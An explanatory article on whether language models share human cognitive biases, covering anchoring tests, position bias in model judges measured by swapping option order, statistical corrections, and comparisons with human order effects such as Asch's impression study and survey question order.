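# Do language models share human cognitive biases? Order effects, anchoring and self-preference in automated decisions

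## What is a cognitive bias, and how would one show in a language model?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure, in one direction, from the standard a judgement should meet. For example, a shopper may favour the first product on a list because it comes first, or a buyer's estimate of a house's value may move towards an asking price he knows is absurd. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since the early 1970s. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same kinds of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and have often found skewed answers there too. The results matter in practice because companies and researchers now use these models to sort job applications, pick products, mark essays and grade the output of other models.

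A cognitive bias is different from prejudice against a social group. A model that prefers whichever answer comes first has a cognitive bias even if this harms nobody. But a cognitive bias can also disadvantage some ethnic groups more than others. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically and the model favours those near the top, applicants called Young or Zhang are at a disadvantage, and surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups.

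### Heuristics and the errors they leave

The modern study of these errors goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people mostly estimate probabilities and quantities using heuristics, shortcuts that use only part of the relevant information. They compared this to judging distance by eye. Far objects look less sharp than near ones, so people use sharpness to judge distance, and this usually works. But relying on sharpness also causes errors in a predictable direction. People overestimate distances in poor visibility, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days.

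Judgements of probability go wrong in a similar way. Told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, people rate him a likely librarian because he resembles their picture of one. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut representativeness. It leaves out how many librarians there are, and farmers are far more common. In one experiment subjects read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. Some subjects had learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by a factor for how well the sketch fits engineers better than lawyers. That factor is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when one divides one set of odds by the other:

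(70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.44

The odds should therefore have been more than five times higher in the group with more engineers, but the subjects gave practically the same answers for both groups. They knew how to use the group's make-up, since they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3 when they had no sketch. When they were given a sketch with no useful information, they answered 0.5 for both groups.

Heuristics can't be observed directly, and many mental processes could produce any single judgement. As Thorstad reconstructs it in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, psychologists therefore inferred heuristics from errors, because each heuristic produces a characteristic bias that is odd and specific enough to count as evidence for it. One example is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Subjects heard a list of well-known men and women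 and then judged which sex had more names on it. They picked the sex with the more famous names, whichever it was, whereas plain miscounting would have produced errors both ways. However, the inference depends on how well the tester can rule out rival explanations, and a program built very differently from a brain might show the same bias for some other reason.

### Norms and noise

Calling an answer an error requires a standard. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) defines an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Someone who violates a rule at random is not biased, such as a referee so incompetent that his wrong calls favor either team by chance. Many biases also violate a symmetry requirement, that one should treat like cases alike. Because Kelly's account covers coins and dice as well as people, one can call a language model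 biased without first deciding whether it has a mind.

The definition may be too broad. It seems to count a pupil's habitual mistake in long division as a bias. A reviewer of *Bias* adds the example of a referee who always misapplies the same rule, equally against both teams. His errors follow a pattern, yet few people would call him biased. Kelly answers that he wants the theoretically useful notion close to the everyday word, and accepts that the two will differ in some marginal cases. The breadth does little harm when testing models, because a mistake that a model makes in the same direction every time is worth knowing about, whether or not we call it a bias.

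Distinguishing bias from noise matters more. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, with no consistent direction. Suppose two examiners each mark the same essay five times, and the correct mark is 70.

| | Five marks | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 74, 75, 75, 75, 76 | +5 | 25.4 |
| Examiner B | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 0 | 50 |

A has a bias of five points and very little noise, while B is noisy but unbiased. Averaging B's marks gives exactly 70, but averaging A's doesn't remove the extra five points. A single mark from A is still usually closer to the truth, because the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 25 + 0.4 for A and 0 + 50 for B.

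### Gigerenzer's objection

So a biased judge can be the more accurate one. This point is part of a long dispute over what the experiments of the 1970s showed. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can beat fuller calculation. Suppose a quiz asks which of two foreign cities is larger. A contestant who has heard of only one can pick that one and will often be right, because people talk more about big cities. A contestant who has heard of both can't use this clue. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) cites models of this kind, which specify when less knowledge gives more accurate inferences. By contrast, he complains, "representativeness" and related terms are labels loose enough to fit almost any result after the fact.

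Gigerenzer also objected to the norms. In the best-known example, subjects read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the longer option. Tversky and Kahneman called this a fallacy, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Gigerenzer replied that "probable" in ordinary English can also mean plausible, and that "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to imply that she is not a feminist when it appears next to the longer option. Between 20 and 50 per cent of participants appear to read it that way. He called norms that ignore what words mean in context "content-blind". When experimenters asked about frequencies instead of the probability of a single case, the share of people committing the supposed fallacy fell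 from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases. Gigerenzer did not deny this, but wanted an account of when the errors appear and when they disappear. He seems to be right about the wording of particular problems, but his argument does not show that biases in general are unreal. It does mean that testers need to say which norm an answer breaks and why that norm fits the task.

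Some norms for identifying bias are easier to justify than others. A judge asked which of two essays is better should give the same verdict when their order is swapped, and it is hard to think of an interpretation of the question under which order should matter. Anchoring is less clear, because a sensible listener may take a number mentioned in passing as a hint. Showing that a judge overrates its own work requires an independent estimate of how good the work is.

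### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token until the reply is complete.

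The probabilities depend on numerical parameters, often billions of them, which the developers set by training. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. In instruction tuning, the developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question rather than adding more questions, as it might have done otherwise. They often add a stage that rewards the kind of reply that people rate highly. Human habits of judgement could enter through the texts, the sample replies or the ratings.

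A model judge is a language model used to choose between, rank or score texts or candidates. Its prompt might contain a question, two answers labelled A and B, and a request to name the better one. The model then gives its verdict as a single token, possibly after writing out long reasoning. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45. If the software samples at random from these probabilities, A wins about 55 times in a hundred. If the software always takes the most probable token, A wins every time, so this setting removes random variation but can turn a slight preference into a constant verdict. Every token in the prompt can affect the probabilities, so the verdict can depend on the answers' labels, their order and any irrelevant number, as well as on their content. Training may teach a model to discount the irrelevant parts, but experiments are needed to tell whether it has.

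Some philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models at all. Thorstad avoids this problem by using a substitute definition, under which a model shows a cognitive bias if the same behaviour would count as one in a person. The experimenters mean roughly the same thing by the term.

### The control-and-treatment score

The usual test gives a model two versions of the same task. The control is neutral, and the treatment adds or changes a feature that should make no difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues) has the largest collection of such tests, covering 30 biases that often come up in management research, chosen from a chart of 188 human biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used the collection to trace where models' biases come from.

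The model plays the role of a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must set aside part of the testing equipment for a new protocol. The control prompt contains the question, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt adds a question before it, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Both offer the same eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model answers the two prompts in separate runs, so it cannot compare them. If the 74 leads the model to choose a higher allocation, the model shows anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen earlier.

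Call the control answer a₁ and the treatment answer a₂. In its simple form the score is

m = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where the tester sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. Here the human bias would raise the treatment answer, so k is −1. A model that answers 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment scores (70 − 50)/70, or about 0.29. If it answers 50% both times it scores 0, and if the treatment answer drops to 40% it scores −0.20. The result always lies between −1 and 1. It measures a relative shift, which takes some getting used to: a move from 10% to 30% is also twenty points but scores 0.67. A fuller version of the formula replaces each answer by its distance from a reference value, for tests where what counts is movement towards a point and not simply up or down.

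One pair of answers proves little, since adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's reply for many reasons. Malberg and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 pairs for each bias, using 200 management scenarios in five variations each, and reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. They also scored a dummy that picked options at random. Its average score was 0.00, as expected from noise without bias. But when they dropped the plus and minus signs before averaging, the dummy scored 0.54, higher than all 20 language models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.40. This weakens the study's comparison of models by "absolute" bias, because scores without signs count noise as bias. The signed averages are the safer guide, although opposite shifts in different scenarios can cancel out.

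The models in that study, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are no longer current. Two of the figures still help in interpreting such scores. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, had the lowest signed average, 0.03, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. A score near zero can therefore reflect incompetence rather than a lack of bias. On status-quo bias, the human tendency to leave things as they are, the average was −0.42, which means the models leaned systematically towards change, the opposite of what people do.

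The score also assumes that the added feature is irrelevant. When Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring, they produced the number by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The allocation prompt doesn't indicate that 74 is arbitrary, and a manager asked that question might reasonably conclude that somebody expected a figure of about that size. A positive score shows that the number affected the answer, but whether the model made a mistake is a separate question, of the kind Gigerenzer raised.

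Model judges allow cleaner tests. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, compare pairs of answers from two unnamed systems. They added a remark that one system likes to eat apples and oranges, then moved the remark to the other system and asked again. They counted the pairs in which the model chose the system described in the remark both times. A judge choosing at random would do this in 25 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 did it in 0.7 per cent and GPT-3.5 in 0.1 per cent. When the remark instead said that 80 per cent of people preferred one system, the figures rose to 21 per cent for GPT-4 and 52 per cent for GPT-3.5.

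GPT-3.5's figure is twice what random choice would give, so noise alone cannot account for it. GPT-4's 21 per cent is harder to interpret. It is below the rate expected from random choice, but the fruit had almost no effect on GPT-4's verdicts, which suggests that it was not choosing at random. To settle the matter, one would also need to count the pairs in which the verdict went against the remark both times. If there were only noise, these would be as common as pairs in which the verdict followed the remark both times, so a difference between the two counts would point to bias.

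## How much does the order of options sway a model's choice?

In the swap test, testers check whether order sways a model judge by showing it the same pair of options in both orders, in separate runs, and comparing the verdicts. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, Zheng and colleagues reported that models' verdicts often changed when the options were swapped. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite later studies in which 25 to 50 per cent of verdicts changed. Many of the models in those early studies are now out of date. The effect persists in many newer models, but its size and direction vary greatly between judges.

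### What a swap test can show

Call the two options X and Y. The judge sees X first in one run and Y first in the other.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Same content twice (likewise Y and Y) |
| X | Y | First slot twice |
| Y | X | Second slot twice |
| Equal | Equal, X or Y | Stable tie if both say "equal", otherwise a disagreement (likewise with the runs reversed) |

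Showing a judge the same two options in both orders can reveal errors without an answer key. The order can't change which option is better, so a judge that picks a different option each time was wrong at least once. Consistent choices don't show that the judge is right, because it may have picked the worse option both times.

Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. A verdict that changes when the options are swapped doesn't prove this bias, because a judge that tossed a coin would also pick the same slot twice in half of all pairs. The sign of bias is a difference between how often the judge picks the first slot twice and how often it picks the second slot twice. Psychologists call extra weight for what comes first primacy, and for what comes last, recency.

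### How often the verdict follows the slot

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries (six per article) in both orders. In a first trial, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons with a clear winner, so the researchers had the models revise their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won only 57 per cent. They also tried two layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge that had to name a winner picked the same slot in both orders.

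| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The two counts for each layout add up to between 24 per cent (GPT-OSS-120b, article after) and 53 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.1, article before). DeepSeek's total is almost all position bias, since it picked the first slot twice about fifty times as often as the second. GPT-OSS-120b picked each slot twice about equally often, which could reflect inconsistent choices with no preferred slot, or opposite preferences on different articles that cancelled out.

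In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also put the article first, but its judges leaned towards the later summary, which was further from the article. The judges answered with a single letter and could declare a tie. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 pairs. It chose the later slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the later slot, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, at 68 to 38.

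Yet GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where that response won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. So a model can't be called "primacy-biased" in general, because the direction of the bias depends on the judge, the task and the prompt together.

Norman and colleagues tested the widest range of judges, 21 models on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. They measured how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first departed from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.045, about half the figure for GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that three models built to reason at length would all stay below 0.05, but of the three, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

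These figures look small partly because of how the measure works. Let F be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot twice, and S the share in which it picks the second slot twice. If every verdict names a winner, a pair with a consistent winner gives each slot one vote, so the first slot's share of the votes differs from one half by (F − S)/2. GPT-5.4's 0.083 therefore means that its verdict changed with the order on at least 16.6 per cent of pairs, and possibly many more. In the summary experiment, GPT-4o-mini with the article first would score 0.033 on this measure, although it contradicted itself on 28 per cent of pairs.

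Asking the same question again does not expose the position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95, yet they had the strongest position bias of all the judges tested. The newest of these judges came out in the first half of 2026, so the rates may not hold for models released since.

### A formula with an order term

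Statisticians had a way of describing such judges long before language models existed. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the standard model of paired comparisons. In its simplest form,

P(first wins) = s(q₁ − q₂ + b)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the first and second options as the judge rates them, and b is the order term, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second. The logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with s(0) = 0.5. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate b to each of 21 model judges, using more than 410,000 verdicts collected in both orders, and found that b was positive for some judges and negative for others.

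Suppose one answer is better by 0.4. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability s(0.4) = 0.60 in either order. A judge with b = 0.8 picks it with probability s(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.77 when it comes first and s(0.4 − 0.8) = 0.40 when it comes second, so in the second case the worse answer wins more often.

A tester who used only one order could not tell position bias from a difference in quality. A win rate of 0.77 for the answer shown first fits a quality gap of 1.2 and no bias just as well as it fits two equal answers and a position bias, b, of 1.2. A tester who uses both orders can separate the two by converting each win rate p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The better answer's log-odds are 1.2 when it is first and −0.4 when it is second. Half their sum is the quality gap, 0.4, and half their difference is b, 0.8.

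Converted to this scale, the estimates in *BayesJudge* are about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last is too close to zero to count as a clear bias. With b = −4.7 and two equally good summaries, a model picks the one shown first in less than 1% of the verdicts that name a winner.

### Why close options suffer most

If the software always takes the most probable verdict, the first option wins whenever q₁ − q₂ + b is above zero. Order then decides exactly those pairs whose quality gap, |q₁ − q₂|, is smaller than |b|. The same judge will therefore change its verdicts with order more often on a test made up mostly of near-ties than on one where most pairs differ widely in quality.

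The evidence mostly fits this. A 2025 study by Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers. Zarei and colleagues cite that finding, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) does too. LechMazur (2026), who posts model benchmarks on X, tested very close options by having models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its verdict in 45 per cent of the pairs with decisive verdicts. Coin-tossing would produce 50 per cent, so that figure alone could be noise. But the models picked the story shown first 63 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 66 per cent of pairs, more than coin-tossing can explain.

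The order of options does not always change the overall result. In *AgentLens* (2026), a model judge compared the work of two coding agents, one running Claude Opus and the other running the weaker Claude Haiku with its reasoning switched off. Each of the five averaged measures favoured the same agent before and after the order was swapped, though averages can hide reversals in single comparisons.

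Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were. The pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were barely more similar than the rest (0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 means the same). But all the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, which left little room for a difference to appear. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar quality, since two summaries can share most of their words while one gets a key fact wrong.

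In a control experiment in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie did so every time they saw the same plain text twice. Order affected their verdicts only when one of the two texts contained what looked like citations.

### Place or label?

In most of these prompts, the first option is also labelled A, so a judge that seems to favour the first position might instead favour the letter. Researchers can test this directly by varying position and letter separately, for instance by printing option B above option A in half of the prompts.

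The summary experiment offers indirect evidence, because each slot kept its letter in both layouts and only the article moved. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 went from strongly favouring the first slot to favouring the second. A constant bias toward the letter A can't produce that reversal, though it could still strengthen or weaken an effect of position.

Scoring rubrics isolate the effect of order more cleanly. A rubric is an ordered list of possible scores, say 1 to 5, with a description of what earns each, and the judge picks one for a single text. Xu and colleagues gave six open-weight models the same five-point rubrics in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position exactly twice. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 per cent of the time and the first only 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20b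 favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8 per cent of the time and the last 16.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120b's choices were nearly even.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that adds up how well a score suits the text, how much the judge favors that score in general, and how much it favors the score's position among the options. The second term accounts for a judge that gives every text a four. Including the position term still improved the fit in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, so position has an effect separate from any general preference for particular scores.

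The order of options also changes results that people use. For each question or article, the judges scored four competing texts, once with the ten different orders and once with the usual order repeated ten times. The top-scoring text differed between the two on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. A consistent bias towards one position doesn't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120b had almost no position bias on average and still changed its winner on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

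The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a single prompt asked for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. A criterion's average score shifted by at most 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

### What asking in both orders repairs, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and b = 0.8, the better answer wins 77% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, for an average of 58.5%. Averaging fixes the most serious problem, which is that an option can gain from its position. Under the formula, equally good options average exactly 50% whatever the value of b, and the better option always averages more than 50%.

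The average of 0.585 is below the unbiased 0.599 because averaging probabilities pulls the result towards one half. The effect is small here but large for a strongly biased judge. With b = −4.7, the same gap of 0.4 gives an average of 0.504, which looks like a tie. An averaged win rate near one half can therefore mean that the options are equally good or that their order almost entirely determined the judge's choice. Cai and colleagues add that averaged probabilities generally no longer fit a single scale of quality. They estimate b for each judge and remove it. In the first example, this means averaging the log-odds, 1.2 and −0.4, to recover the gap of 0.4 and the probability of 0.599. This correction is only as good as the formula, which assumes that a judge has the same b for every pair.

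A stricter rule counts a win only if the same option wins in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. If the two verdicts in the example are independent random draws, the better answer wins both in 31 per cent of pairs, the worse answer wins both in 14 per cent, and 55 per cent have no winner. The better answer wins 69 per cent of the pairs that count, and this figure does not depend on b. The rule requires twice as many runs and discards more than half of the pairs. Most of that loss comes from noise, because even an unbiased judge that sampled its verdicts at random would contradict itself in 48 per cent of pairs.

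Losses of this size occur in practice. *WARP* (2026) turns contradictory verdicts into ties, and Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46 per cent of comparisons. Norman and colleagues had found almost no lean towards either position in the same model on MT-Bench (0.008). Readers can't tell from a tie made from contradictory verdicts whether the texts were equally good, the judge was inconsistent, or the order decided the verdict.

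When Zarei and colleagues let the judge say "equal", this change on its own increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders in 12.8 per cent of pairs, down from 27.1, but in another 26.4 per cent it said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 said "equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53 to 70 per cent, so offering the option had changed its other answers.

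The "equal" option worked better when the judges assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing. Together, the analysis and the "equal" option cut disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent compared with the same procedure without either. But the judges then chose "equal" in both orders in 51 to 67 per cent of cases, and chose the same summary both times in only 9 to 29 per cent. No people rated these summaries, so we don't know whether the ties were correct.

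A five-point rubric can be ordered in 120 ways, but averaging a judge's scores over a few of them gives most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings and found that averaging over three different orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement from ten orders, and five gave 87 per cent. Repeating one order ten times gave 8 per cent. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and the benefit of averaging was clearest for the judges with the strongest bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made practically no difference.

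## Do models show the same order effects as people?

Order affects people's judgements too, but psychologists use the term "order effect" for several different findings. On some tasks people give more weight to what comes first, and on others to what comes last. In surveys, one question can also change the answer to the next. A model that favours the last item may therefore match people in one experiment and differ from them in another.

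### Memory, ballots and evidence in sequence

In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave people lists of 10 to 40 words and asked them to recall as many as they could, in any order. They best remembered the first three or four words and the last eight or so. The test doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the whole list stays in the prompt while the model answers. The nearest equivalent is finding one fact in a long prompt. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that the models of that time did this best when the fact was near the beginning or the end, which resembles the human pattern.

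Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied how the order of names on the ballot affected voters in 118 contests in Ohio's 1992 elections, where the order varied between precincts. In a 1998 paper, they reported an effect in about half of the contests, nearly always in favour of the candidate listed first, who gained about 2.5 percentage points on average. The effect was larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Model judges differ from voters in that some favour the first option and others the last, often by far more than 2.5 points. The conditions look similar, though, since order matters most to voters who have little other information and to model judges when the options are close in quality.

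People who weigh evidence piece by piece often give too much weight to the latest piece. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of how this happens. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 0.5 chance of being true. Supporting evidence moves that belief halfway to 1, and equally strong opposing evidence moves it halfway to 0. If the supporting evidence comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the opposing evidence comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. Bayes' rule would give the same final belief in either order.

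Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy instead when people judge only once, after a short series of simple items, because they then start from the first item and adjust too little for the rest. Testing whether a model behaves like this requires presenting the same evidence both ways, with a judgement after each piece and with a single judgement at the end. None of the experiments described below did that, but one tested a single judgement at the end.

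### Impressions from a list of adjectives

In 1946 Solomon Asch described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same words in reverse order. The group that heard the good qualities first formed the better impression.

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted this experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The test used 200 pairs of imaginary job candidates. Both candidates in a pair were described with the same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable, but one description listed the favourable ones first. In one version, the model received both descriptions together and chose which candidate to interview. In the other, it received each description in a separate prompt and scored the candidate from 1 to 5. The table shows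 the percentage of pairs with each result.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the candidate with good qualities first | 65.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Chose the candidate with bad qualities first | 31 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Made no choice | 3.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Scored good qualities first higher | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Scored bad qualities first higher | 23 | 59 | 17.5 |
| Gave equal scores | 67.5 | 39.5 | 77.5 |

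When asked to choose between two candidates described with the same qualities in opposite orders, only GPT-4o showed the primacy effect that Asch found in people, favoring the candidate whose good qualities came first. Claude declined every time, correctly replying that the two candidates had exactly the same characteristics. When the models scored each candidate separately, all three tended to favor the one whose bad qualities came first. Gemini scored that candidate higher in 118 pairs and lower in only three, a split far too uneven to be chance. The separate scores match Asch's experiment more closely than the choices do, because each of his groups heard only one description.

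The models showed recency in a task with a few simple items and one judgement at the end, where Hogarth and Einhorn would expect primacy from people. GPT-4o also reversed its preference between the two versions, although the adjectives were the same and both tests were on the same day. However, GPT-4o and Claude gave both members of most pairs the same score, so order did not affect those scores.

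### The order of answers in a survey

Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used the term "response-order effects" for changes in answers caused by reordering the options of a closed survey question. People tend to favour early options when they read the list themselves and late options when an interviewer reads it aloud.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine models. They ran each question 25 times with the options in their usual order and 25 times in reverse. All nine models chose the usual first option more often when it was moved to the end. The increase ranged from 5 to 189 per cent for eight of them. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 2,027 per cent, or about 21 times as often, so the model must have chosen that option less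 than 5 per cent of the time when it came first.

A later version of the study covered 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that it found recency effects in almost all of the models. The nine models in the original version included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, but most were small, and all are now old.

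Rupprecht and colleagues compare this preference for later options to that of people in spoken interviews. But the models received the questions as text, and people who read a questionnaire tend to favour the early options. The models also differed from people when the scale had no "don't know" option. Some people who would have chosen it pick the middle of the scale instead, but no model did this consistently.

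The size of the effect varied greatly between models. After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same spread of answers on 69 per cent of the questions, and the smallest Llama model on none. Larger models were generally more consistent, although Mistral 7B, one of the smaller ones, gave the same spread on 68 per cent. The question matters too. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) varied the order of answers, among other things, for more than thirty models. All the models agreed on some questions regardless of these changes, but their answers were split on others.

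### When one question changes the next

The order of questions can also change people's answers. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and the same about Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half the Gore question. Fifty per cent said yes for Clinton when his question came first and 57 per cent when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 and 60 per cent. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) examines this poll alongside three others from the same collection.

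| Gallup poll | Per cent when the question came first | Per cent when it came second | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore is honest (1997) | 50 / 68 | 57 / 60 | Consistency |
| Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole is honest (1995) | 41 / 60 | 33 / 64 | Contrast |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people / the reverse (1996) | 41 / 46 | 53 / 56 | Additive |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame (1999) | 64 / 45 | 52 / 33 | Subtractive |

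The gap between the two politicians shrank in the first poll and grew in the second. In the third poll, both figures rose when the question came second, and in the fourth, both fell. An earlier question can also affect answers to a broader one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78 per cent of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88 per cent said so when asked right after a question about President Bush's performance.

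People show four patterns of order effects, so a tester can match almost any shift in a model's answers to one of them. A better comparison needs something that stays the same across all four.

### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, proposed such a regularity for the pair of answers each person gives. The next table gives the Clinton–Gore results as percentages of respondents who gave a yes or no answer to each question, so the ratings it implies differ somewhat from the ones above.

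| Who is honest? | Clinton question first (447 people) | Gore question first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Only Clinton | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Only Gore | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| Neither | 28.9 | 21.3 |

Putting Gore first moved about seven points from "neither" to "both", which raised both men's ratings. But the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions, the sum of the middle rows, barely changed. As a probability it was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, let

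q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first)

The QQ ("quantum question") equality is the prediction that q = 0. Ordinary probability theory doesn't require this, because different people answer in each order. Order effects can be large and still satisfy the equality, as long as they don't change how often a person's answers to the two questions differ.

Wang and Busemeyer used the mathematics of quantum physics to derive the prediction that the answers to two questions will differ equally often whichever question comes first. Their model doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. It represents a person's belief as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, and the person approaches the next question from there. In the simplest version, the chance that the second answer differs from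 the first depends only on the angle between the two questions, which is the same in either order.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, reported strong support for the equality in a much larger collection of data, which Inside Science describes as 70 surveys and two experiments. The equality fails in the Rose–Jackson poll, where disagreement was 34 per cent in one order and 19 per cent in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their theory predicts this failure, because the interviewers described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The second answer therefore followed new information as well as an earlier question.

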